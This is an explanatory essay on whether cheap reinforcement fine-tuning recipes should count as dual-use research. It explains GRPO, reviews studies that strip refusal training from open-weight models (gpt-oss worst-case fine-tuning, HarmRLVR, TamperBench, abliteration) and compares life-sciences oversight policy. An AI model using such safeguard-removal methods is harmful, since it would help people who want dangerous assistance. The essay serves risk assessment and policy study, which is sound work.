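# Should cheap reinforcement fine-tuning recipes be treated as dual-use research?

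## How reinforcement fine-tuning works and what a recipe contains

Reinforcement fine-tuning changes how an AI model behaves after its main training. A developer gives the model a set of questions, has it answer each one several times, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. It has become the standard way to make language models better at mathematics and programming. Researchers publish their methods, often with the code and data, and a training run on a small model can cost less than $50.

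Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that reinforcement fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The life sciences use the term "dual-use research of concern" for work with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, broad harm. A recipe is the published information that a stranger would need to repeat a training result. Should a cheap recipe for reinforcement fine-tuning count as dual-use research of concern?

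The question has become pressing because the models that anyone can download are now good. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, said in a November 2025 talk that they were only a few months behind the best commercial models and that new ones arrived every few weeks (Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). Versions that never refuse have also multiplied. In May 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Abliteration edits a model directly, without reinforcement learning, so that it stops refusing. Abliterated models outnumber those stripped of safeguards by other means. People were therefore already removing safeguards when reinforcement fine-tuning became another way to do it, and much of the dispute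 is about how much it adds.

### Open weights and safety training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. Companies that sell closed models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, keep the weights on their own servers, so customers send in questions and get back answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* notes that users of these models range from individual programmers to hospitals. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, lists several benefits: less wealthy groups can take part in AI research, a few large companies have less control of the market, and users can run a model without sharing their data with anyone. NTIA also lists ease of distribution as a risk, since altered versions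 spread as easily as the original.

In pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) describes the aims of post-training as better reasoning, closer agreement with social values and a better fit to what users want. Post-training includes safety training, in which the developer shows the model examples of refusing dangerous requests, or rewards it for refusing them, until it refuses fairly reliably.

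That training changes the model's weights somewhat and adds nothing else. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the ability to solve an equation, not in a separate component that a user would have to break into. Anyone with a copy of the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped.

Safeguards can also include filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Filters run on the company's servers and are not part of the weights, so an open-weight model's trained tendency to refuse is often its only safeguard. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of computers that run open models, and warned that criminals could take over these computers and use them outside the guardrails of the big platforms (Reuters, carried by Aaj TV as *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*).

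### Imitation and reward

There are two main ways to fine-tune a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects questions with good written answers and adjusts the model until its answers resemble them. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) note in *Tina* that expert demonstrations can be expensive to obtain and that a model trained on them may learn only to imitate them shallowly.

Reinforcement fine-tuning requires a way to score the model's outputs, rather than written answers for the model to imitate. For many tasks this is much less work, because recognising a correct answer is easier than writing one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a simple automatic check gives the score. The check might compare the final answer to a maths question with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal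 of RLVR as maximising the expected value of a reward that is either 0 or 1, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Checking a maths answer costs almost nothing, as the cost estimates in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assume.

Lakshya Chaudhry of Purdue University ran a fairly clean test of whether the reward adds anything that imitation could not supply (Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*). A model with 4 billion parameters solved synthetic counting problems, each with a single whole number as the answer. In one arm, the model answered each of up to 100 training problems 192 times, a program removed the wrong answers, and the model then trained on its own correct ones, which is a form of imitation. The other arm used reinforcement learning with the same problems and the same checker. Reinforcement learning scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on new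 problems, even though Chaudhry tuned the imitation method over 27 trial runs and took the reinforcement settings almost unchanged from earlier work. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning also trains on the wrong answers, making them less likely, while imitation discards them. The test covered only one artificial task and one small model, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

### One question, four answers

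Chaudhry's test and most of the cheap recipes use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm called PPO. PPO trains a second model, usually of similar size, alongside the one being fine-tuned to predict how well an answer will score. This prediction is the baseline, and an answer counts as good if it scores higher. Instead of using a second model, GRPO has the model being fine-tuned answer the same question several times and uses the average score as the baseline, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

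An ordinary question might be, "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How many minutes does the journey take?" The correct answer is 155.

The model first produces a group of answers, with some randomness so that they differ. Suppose its four answers are 155, 145, 235 and 165.

A program then checks each one against the known answer. The first gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

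Next comes the step that gives the algorithm its name. For each answer it computes an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25. Their squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which average 0.1875. The square root of that average is the standard deviation, 0.433, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero.

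Last, the algorithm changes the weights. It makes every piece of text in the correct answer a little more likely, in proportion to 1.73, and every piece of the wrong answers a little less likely, in proportion to 0.58. A cap limits how far a single update can go. A penalty also grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of a reference copy, normally the model before this training, to discourage changes that would erode its other abilities. The cycle then repeats with new batches of questions, some hundreds of times.

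Some versions compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size, which would give 0.5 here and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention. Dividing by the standard deviation is itself optional. It makes a rare success count for more, so one correct answer in a group of eight would have an advantage of 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias that can be useful, because without the division the algorithm gives less weight to hard questions that the model only occasionally gets right. The drift penalty has also become optional. *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used piece of free training software, says the penalty is off by default and describes leaving it out as common practice.

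GRPO can only strengthen something that the model already does some of the time. If all four answers to a question are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

This fits growing evidence that such training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model solved 98 of 100 problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. The trained models did no better on that measure (about 96), but they were right on 70 to 77% of single attempts, up from 42.5%. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reinforcement-trained versions of them, four pairs in all. The two models in a pair had a different top choice for the next piece of text at only 1 to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained version's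 choice was nearly always among the original's top five, and on average about its second.

They then inserted the trained model's choices at just those positions while the original model wrote the rest, and this matched the trained model's full accuracy. Replacing every choice on which two models differ will more or less reproduce the second model's answer by construction, so the informative part is how few replacements it took. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and most of it from small models, so it does not rule out that longer training on a larger model could teach something new. Still, it gives a reason to ask separately whether a published recipe changes which of its abilities a model will use and whether it gives the model abilities that it lacked.

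### What the reward stands for

The algorithm in the worked example did arithmetic on four numbers and used no information about trains or minutes. The formula is the same whether the numbers come from another trained model that rates the answers, as in the original work by Shao and colleagues, or from a simple check, as in most RLVR work.

The software needs only one number per answer, and an earlier edition of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* shows how varied the rewards can be. One example reward is higher the closer an answer is to 20 characters long, and another favours longer answers. Others check an answer's layout or whether it is correct.

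Chaudhry tested the effect of changing only the reward. Three runs used the same model, problems and settings, but one rewarded correct answers, one rewarded stating a final answer whether right or wrong, and one assigned rewards by coin flip. Before training, the model got 67.3% of the test problems right. After training, it got 78.7% right with the correctness reward, 63.7% with the format reward and 47.7% with the random one. The format reward did raise the share of sampled answers with a clearly stated final answer from 77% to 99%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact values are rough, but the pattern fits the arithmetic, which moves the model toward whatever earns reward.

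### What a recipe contains

A full recipe includes the name of the starting model, the training questions, the scoring rule, the algorithm and its settings, and the software that runs the training. Some researchers release more than this, such as Wang and colleagues, who published their code, the logs of every training run, the testing scripts, and the trained models.

Much of a recipe's value is the trial and error it saves. Wang and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would cost $526, but someone with their recipe could repeat the best result for $9. Wang and colleagues had themselves saved money by taking most of their settings from two earlier open projects, as Chaudhry did.

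Recipes do not always transfer well, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool, and compared three scoring rules. The rule that the field normally uses gave the worst results, even when they were scored by that same rule. The study concludes that small models need their own work on reward design. Dang and Ngo saw fast gains in the first 50 to 100 steps of training, but after about 200 steps accuracy fell and the model began mixing languages. Someone with the right files may still need some judgement about when to stop training.

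People publish at least five different things as "recipes", and some leave the reader much more work than others. Discussions of whether to restrict recipes easily go wrong as a result.

1. A general algorithm. GRPO is one. It has no subject matter, and a reader has to supply the model, the questions, the scores and the programming.
2. Training software and methods that cut costs. Hugging Face's free trainer turns the algorithm into a few lines of code. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, which is how Wang and colleagues kept their bill so low. These tools serve every kind of training equally.
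3. The finding that training can reverse a model's safeguards. Researchers can report that a model refused most dangerous requests before some further training and few of them afterwards, and leave out how they did it. A reader learns that the attempt is worth making, and developers learn that they have a problem.
4. A detailed method or working code for reversing safeguards. Here somebody has already made the choices that the general tools leave open, and the reader has only to run it.
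5. The altered model. Whoever downloads it needs no training, no knowledge of the method and no hardware beyond what it takes to run the model. The thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face are of this kind.

A single publication can contain several of these. A paper on safeguard removal might report the finding, describe the method, link to the code and release the resulting model, and the researchers could withhold any of the last three and still publish the finding. GRPO and LoRA, by contrast, have been public for years, and nearly all of their uses have nothing to do with safeguards. Anyone who proposes treating "reinforcement fine-tuning recipes" as dual-use has to specify which of the five they mean.

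### What ordinary training costs

The word "cheap" also needs care, because published prices for ordinary RLVR on mathematics and similar tasks range from a few dollars to six figures, depending on the model's size and the length of training. The table gives a selection. Akgül and colleagues collected several of the figures from SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepScaleR, which are open projects to train models in mathematical reasoning. The A40, L40S, A100 and H100 are Nvidia GPUs, the specialised chips on which this training runs.

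| Training run | Parameters | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, best model | 1.5 billion | two L40S GPUs | $9, including testing |
| Dang and Ngo | 1.5 billion | four A40 GPUs, within 24 hours | $42 |
| DeepScaleR, in Akgül and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 3,800 hours of A100 time | about $4,500 |
| Chaudhry, one run | 4 billion | one H100, about 5 to 9 hours | about $13 to $22 |
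| SimpleRL-Zoo, in Akgül and colleagues | 7 billion | 240 hours of H100 time | $600 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, in Akgül and colleagues | 32 billion | about 2,300 hours of H100 time | $5,737 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, in Akgül and colleagues | 32 billion | estimate from the project's training scripts | $103,000 |

The dollar figure for Chaudhry's run uses Akgül and colleagues' rental price of $2.49 an hour for an H100 in April 2026. *CaRL-EM* (2026) lists higher prices at other providers, from about $3 an hour at Google to $10 at Oracle, so the same job can cost four times as much depending on the provider. None of the figures includes wages, and most leave out the failed runs before the successful one.

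The cheapest runs in the table cost so little because they start from a model that someone else paid to pretrain. According to *Puro-2B* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.2-3B from scratch costs over $1.5 million, and reproducing SmolLM3-3B, another open 3-billion-parameter model, costs more than $700,000. Pretraining is also getting cheaper. The Puro team trained a respectable 2-billion-parameter model for under $6,900, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* puts the pretraining of one 4-billion-parameter research model at about $26,000. A $9 or $42 fine-tuning run on a downloaded model still costs less than a hundredth of either figure.

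Reinforcement learning may not be the cheapest way to get this effect. Akgül and colleagues' method collects a few hundred answers from the original model, finds the points where the model was most uncertain, and trains it only at those points, toward the choices that led to correct answers. The method uses no reinforcement learning, so a rule that named only reinforcement learning would not cover it. On average, models trained this way roughly matched the reinforcement-trained models on six maths tests. The method cost $4 to $8 for models of up to 7 billion parameters and $25 for one of 32 billion.

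However, the lowest costs are all for small models, while Casper's "few months behind" describes the best open-weight models, which can be vastly larger. DeepSeek-R1, which made this style of training famous, builds on a model with 671 billion parameters. Dang and Ngo consider models of that size impractical for most organisations outside the big technology companies to run, let alone train. A $9 run trains a model less than a four-hundredth of that size, so we can't infer from its cost how much the same training would cost for the strongest open-weight models.

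## What experiments show about removing safeguards

Safeguard removal trains a model to stop refusing requests, while capability training aims to make it better at something dangerous. Removing safeguards won't make a model a useful guide to virology if it has little knowledge of the subject, but it may be enough if the model has a great deal. Most published experiments test safeguard removal alone. The main exception is a risk study that OpenAI published in August 2025, when it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models.

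### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the model as released, but an attacker can change it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models at 117 billion parameters, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

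Their imagined attacker had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training at 2.1 million hours of H100 time, or about $5 million at the rental price that Akgül and colleagues used. The assumed budget is therefore of the same order as the cost of the original training, and more than 20,000 times the cost of the $9 and $42 runs described earlier. The team also used OpenAI's own training software, which is not public. The study is better evidence of what a rich and skilled attacker could do than of what a cheap recipe does to a model this large.

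Wallace and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with a further round of reinforcement learning that needed little tuning. The model then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its score on a hard science test. They described the method only in outline and did not release the altered model.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The largest change came on a set of long written questions about how someone might create a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Much of that gain must come from greater willingness to answer, since a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. On protocol mistakes, where the released model had rarely refused,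 the retrained model still scored below the experts' 54%, even after training for that skill.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on the other three internal biology tests. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models had about the same average score, and gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but only by a small margin. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on laboratory know-how and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on protocols. It had a clear lead only on a new troubleshooting test, where the version without the extra training also led.

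The cybersecurity results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a complete attack from start to finish, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching source code in private but would probably attract attention on a live system.

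Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the original gpt-oss never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. The cybersecurity failures were mostly general ones, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on tasks of that kind. These results fit the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They aren't conclusive, because 264 puzzles is a small training set, and Wallace and colleagues say that further pretraining, which can add knowledge, might achieve more than reinforcement learning did.

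### How the results informed the release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High in both fields. OpenAI also concluded that the release would add little to what open models could already do in biology. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

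The comparison with other open models probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. Nobody had retrained those models in the same way, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. A harder problem is that every developer can make the same comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to be responsible.

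METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published review. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had never published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how the retrained model compared with o3, but not how close either model came to the High threshold.

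### Newer models and newer tests

The comparisons are badly out of date. Their models all date from 2025, when OpenAI was already treating another of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so they have had time to pass o3 by a wide margin. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Forkast, a news site, described an assessment in which K3 helped develop software exploits "without pushback", so an attacker who wants that kind of help has no safeguards to remove.

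At least one other developer has since run a similar study. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning the company's Inkling models to bring out their worst-case capabilities, alongside tests by four outside organisations. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, a conclusion that becomes easier to reach as the existing models improve. Besides comparing capabilities, it considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

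Such tests may become routine. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which treats testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before the release of a leading open model. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour when attackers can tamper with it in realistic ways.

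### Safeguard removal on smaller models

Other researchers have tested removing safeguards from smaller models at much lower cost. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with 64 prompts to reverse the safety training of five models. Its success rate was 96%, compared with 85% for supervised fine-tuning. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt undid the safety training of all 15 language models it tested.

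The name "HarmRLVR" is a little misleading, because the reward in such studies is not strictly verifiable. There is no answer key for whether a reply fulfils a harmful request, so another model has to judge it. That judge can be wrong, and a model trained on its scores may learn to write answers that are detailed and convincing without being correct.

Safeguards can also be removed without reinforcement learning. In *TAMPERBENCH*, the broadest comparison of methods, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of these methods uses reinforcement learning, and most are forms of supervised fine-tuning. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness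 from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was.

Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under its worst attack, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering or misuse. The most effective attack used a specialised method, but it averaged only 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.81 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, though by less, so people can damage safeguards by accident.

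The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, the search found versions of some models that looked very harmful but were nearly useless. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. A study that reports only how often a model complies could count a broken model as a successful attack.

### When the reward is for correct answers

Most of the results so far come from people who were trying to remove safeguards. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 study by researchers at Amazon and Duke University, found that a model's safeguards would probably survive if someone without that aim followed an ordinary RLVR recipe for mathematics. The study compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, each with 7 or 32 billion parameters, with the same models before fine-tuning. Six were trained with RLVR on mathematics or programming,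 and two with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. The researchers gave the models 1,418 unsafe prompts from five collections and used two other models to grade the answers.

The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RLVR but rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. A separate harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 4, barely changed after RLVR (−0.02) and rose by 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning.

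The averages conceal some variation. The table gives the share of harmful answers on the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
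| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Harmfulness fell only in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that had few safeguards to lose, since it gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before further training. The "Instruct" models, which had been trained to follow instructions and refused far more often, all became slightly or somewhat more harmful. The 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 5.8 points is well outside the sampling error of about one point on each figure, although the same model barely changed on the four smaller collections. Because Cho and colleagues tested for a rise in the average over all the pairs, falls in the mathematics model could cancel rises elsewhere.

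The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also imperfect. Other teams made the two supervised models with their own data, so the difference could come partly from the training data. Even so, both supervised models did considerably worse than the RLVR model trained from the same starting model. The table can fairly be read as showing that RLVR on ordinary tasks does much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but not that it does none.

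Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each answer as following one of many possible paths, roughly a line of reasoning. A path r has a probability p(r) in the original model, a chance g(r) of earning the reward, and a chance s(r) of being safe. Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new probability of each path is

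p*(r) = p(r) × w(r) ÷ E[w], where w(r) = exp(g(r) ÷ β)

Here w(r) is a weight that grows with the chance of reward, and E[w] is its average over the original model's paths. Safety does not appear in the formula, so it changes only if it happens to go along with reward:

change in safety = Cov(s, w) ÷ E[w]

The covariance, Cov(s, w), is positive if safe paths tend to earn more reward, negative if they tend to earn less, and zero if the two are unrelated. Suppose a model takes safe paths 80% of the time. If training triples the weight of the unsafe paths and leaves the safe paths unchanged, the safe share falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If training instead triples the weight of a random half of the safe paths and a random half of the unsafe ones, the safe share stays at 80%.

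Cho and colleagues argue that ordinary RLVR should resemble the random half, because a reward for correct mathematics is unrelated to whether the model refuses a dangerous request. The same formula also accounts for the safeguard-removal studies, where unsafe answers are rewarded, so the covariance between reward and safety is negative and safety falls.

The guarantee requires strong conditions: reward and safety must be statistically independent, each path must have a fixed chance of being safe, and training must include the optional drift penalty and reach the ideal balance. Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit on the change in safety when independence fails. But with a weak penalty and a reward that only a minority of the original paths would earn, this limit exceeds 1, which is already the most a probability can change.

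The proof treats each request separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all requests, so training on one kind can change its behaviour on another. Hossain and colleagues saw this when supervised fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards. The proof does not show whether RLVR avoids this problem, but experiments by Cho and colleagues suggest that it mostly does.

### What reinforcement learning adds

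Removing safeguards was already cheap before reinforcement learning was used to do it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, describes how Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. That model is far larger than those in the cheapest reinforcement-learning runs. Another method, abliteration, removes safeguards without fine-tuning.

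Reinforcement learning does change the material an attacker needs. Removing safeguards with supervised fine-tuning requires examples of harmful answers. Liu and colleagues instead used prompts without answers, and the models wrote their own. This difference would matter most in fields where good examples are scarce. It would matter less for simply getting a model to comply, because public collections of harmful examples already exist, and Hossain and colleagues used some of them.

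Reinforcement learning may also do less damage to the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues report that their method preserved general capabilities, and Wallace and colleagues found the same with gpt-oss. This would matter to an attacker with a serious purpose, who wants a model that can still reason. However, in the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, the supervised methods reached high harmfulness scores while reducing the model's knowledge score by at most a tenth, so they are a fairly good alternative.

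The 11-point gap between 96% and 85% is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning works better, but it should be read with some caution. The strength of a supervised attack depends on how thoroughly it is tuned, which is why Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each attack. A better-tuned supervised attack might close part of the gap. The 96% also can't be compared with the other study's 0.74 to 0.90, because the two studies use different prompts and graders. Nobody seems to have run both families of methods, equally well tuned, on the same large models.

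### From compliance to harm

The first uncertainty in these studies is the effect of model size. Liu and colleagues worked mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Microsoft's test had 20 billion. There is little sign that larger models resist better. In early tests by Hossain and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B did about as badly as its smaller relative. The gpt-oss study shows that reinforcement learning can remove the safeguards of a model with 117 billion parameters, at least when experts do it. The uncertainty is more about the resources required. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse them.

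That limits who can make an altered model more than who can use one because, as Tse and colleagues also point out, a single well-funded group could remove the safeguards and post the result.

The larger uncertainty is whether high-scoring instructions would work. A grader that rewards specific and convincing answers doesn't establish this, and small models often write fluent, confident nonsense. The underlying knowledge is also hard to remove. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict.

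Wallace and colleagues came closer to measuring danger than the other studies because their biology tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. But these tests are mostly harmless stand-ins for steps that a weapon-maker would find difficult. None of the studies compared people attempting laboratory work with an altered model to people attempting it with only the original model or a search engine. A refusal rate near 0% means that the model will try to help, but it doesn't measure how useful that help would be to a particular person.

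The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. These actors can already download one of the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, and nobody has measured how much more they would gain from a new recipe for making one.

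## How the life sciences define dual-use research of concern

Biologists had to decide how to handle publications that might be dangerous long before AI researchers did. In 2001 a team in Canberra that was trying to make pest mice infertile reported in the *Journal of Virology* that its engineered mousepox virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, though it doesn't infect people. The following year Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer of Stony Brook University reported in *Science* that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using mail-order DNA.

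The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, asked a committee led by the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink how the country could prevent the destructive use of such research and still allow legitimate work. The committee responded in 2004 with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. Nearly every US policy on such research since then has borrowed from it.

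### The Fink report

In arms control, "dual use" describes a civilian technology that also has military uses. The National Academies committee pointed out that many methods for making live vaccines against viruses also have offensive applications. A rule for everything with a dual use would have covered most of biology, so the committee looked for a much smaller group of experiments that deserved extra attention.

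It identified seven "experiments of concern". The table lists them beside the seven outcomes in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which now governs federally funded research.

| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine |
| Making a microbe resistant to useful drugs | Making an agent resistant to prevention or treatment, or harder to detect |
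| Helping a microbe evade diagnosis or detection | Part of the outcome above |
| Making a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one virulent | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Increasing an agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to spread |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon, for example by making it more stable | Partly covered by the outcome above |
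| Altering the range of hosts | Altering the range of hosts or tissues that an agent infects |
| No separate class | Making a host population more susceptible |
| No separate class, though synthesising smallpox counted as making a weapon | Generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss such experiments before anyone carried them out, or at least before anyone published them in full detail. It considered only microbes and their products, and expected later reviewers to add to the list.

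Review would begin with the local biosafety committees that institutions must have if they take money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for gene-splicing research. About 400 had registered with NIH. A researcher would state on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would weigh the benefits against the dangers, let most projects proceed and refuse any that existing rules forbade. It would send doubtful ones to an expanded version of an NIH advisory committee on gene splicing, and a few might go on to NIH's director. The Fink committee wanted early review because, by the time scientists submit a paper, colleagues may already know much of its content from conversations and conference talks.

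The National Academies committee recommended no government review of publications and left the decisions to scientists and journals. It doubted that a regulation could define in advance which research was appropriate, because judging a risky paper requires expertise in its exact subject and each case has to be considered separately. Leaving methods out of a paper would also stop other scientists from checking the results. Since 1985, US policy had been to keep fundamental research as free of restrictions as possible and to classify whatever needed control. The committee endorsed that policy and rejected an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" research. It thought vague categories would discourage scientists from working on biodefence, and that this was a greater danger at the time than someone publishing harmful results by accident.

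The committee did not think its system would stop a determined attacker, because information about genetic engineering was on the internet and the equipment and expertise were available all over the world. It thought it would be futile to restrict access to biotechnology the way governments restrict fissile material. It also warned that American limits would mainly slow American research unless other countries adopted similar ones. The committee believed scientists had a moral duty to take reasonable steps to avoid contributing to biological weapons, but that nobody could expect them to guarantee their findings would never help anyone make one.

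The committee was fairly relaxed about the published papers. Many scientists thought the poliovirus paper added little to virology and gave bioterrorists no obvious advantage. The committee saw more risk in the mousepox paper and in a third paper, on how smallpox virus evades part of the immune system, but it did not conclude that the journals should have rejected either.

### The 2007 definition

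The Fink committee also proposed a permanent advisory board, which the government set up in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Shea (2007), in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a report for Congress, described the research of concern as work intended to improve scientific understanding and public health that could also produce results useful for biological weapons. This description is still very broad, and NSABB's task was to say which of the research it covers needed oversight.

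The June 2007 report *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research* defines research as "of concern" if, "based on current understanding", it "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, products, or technologies" that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel (military equipment and supplies).

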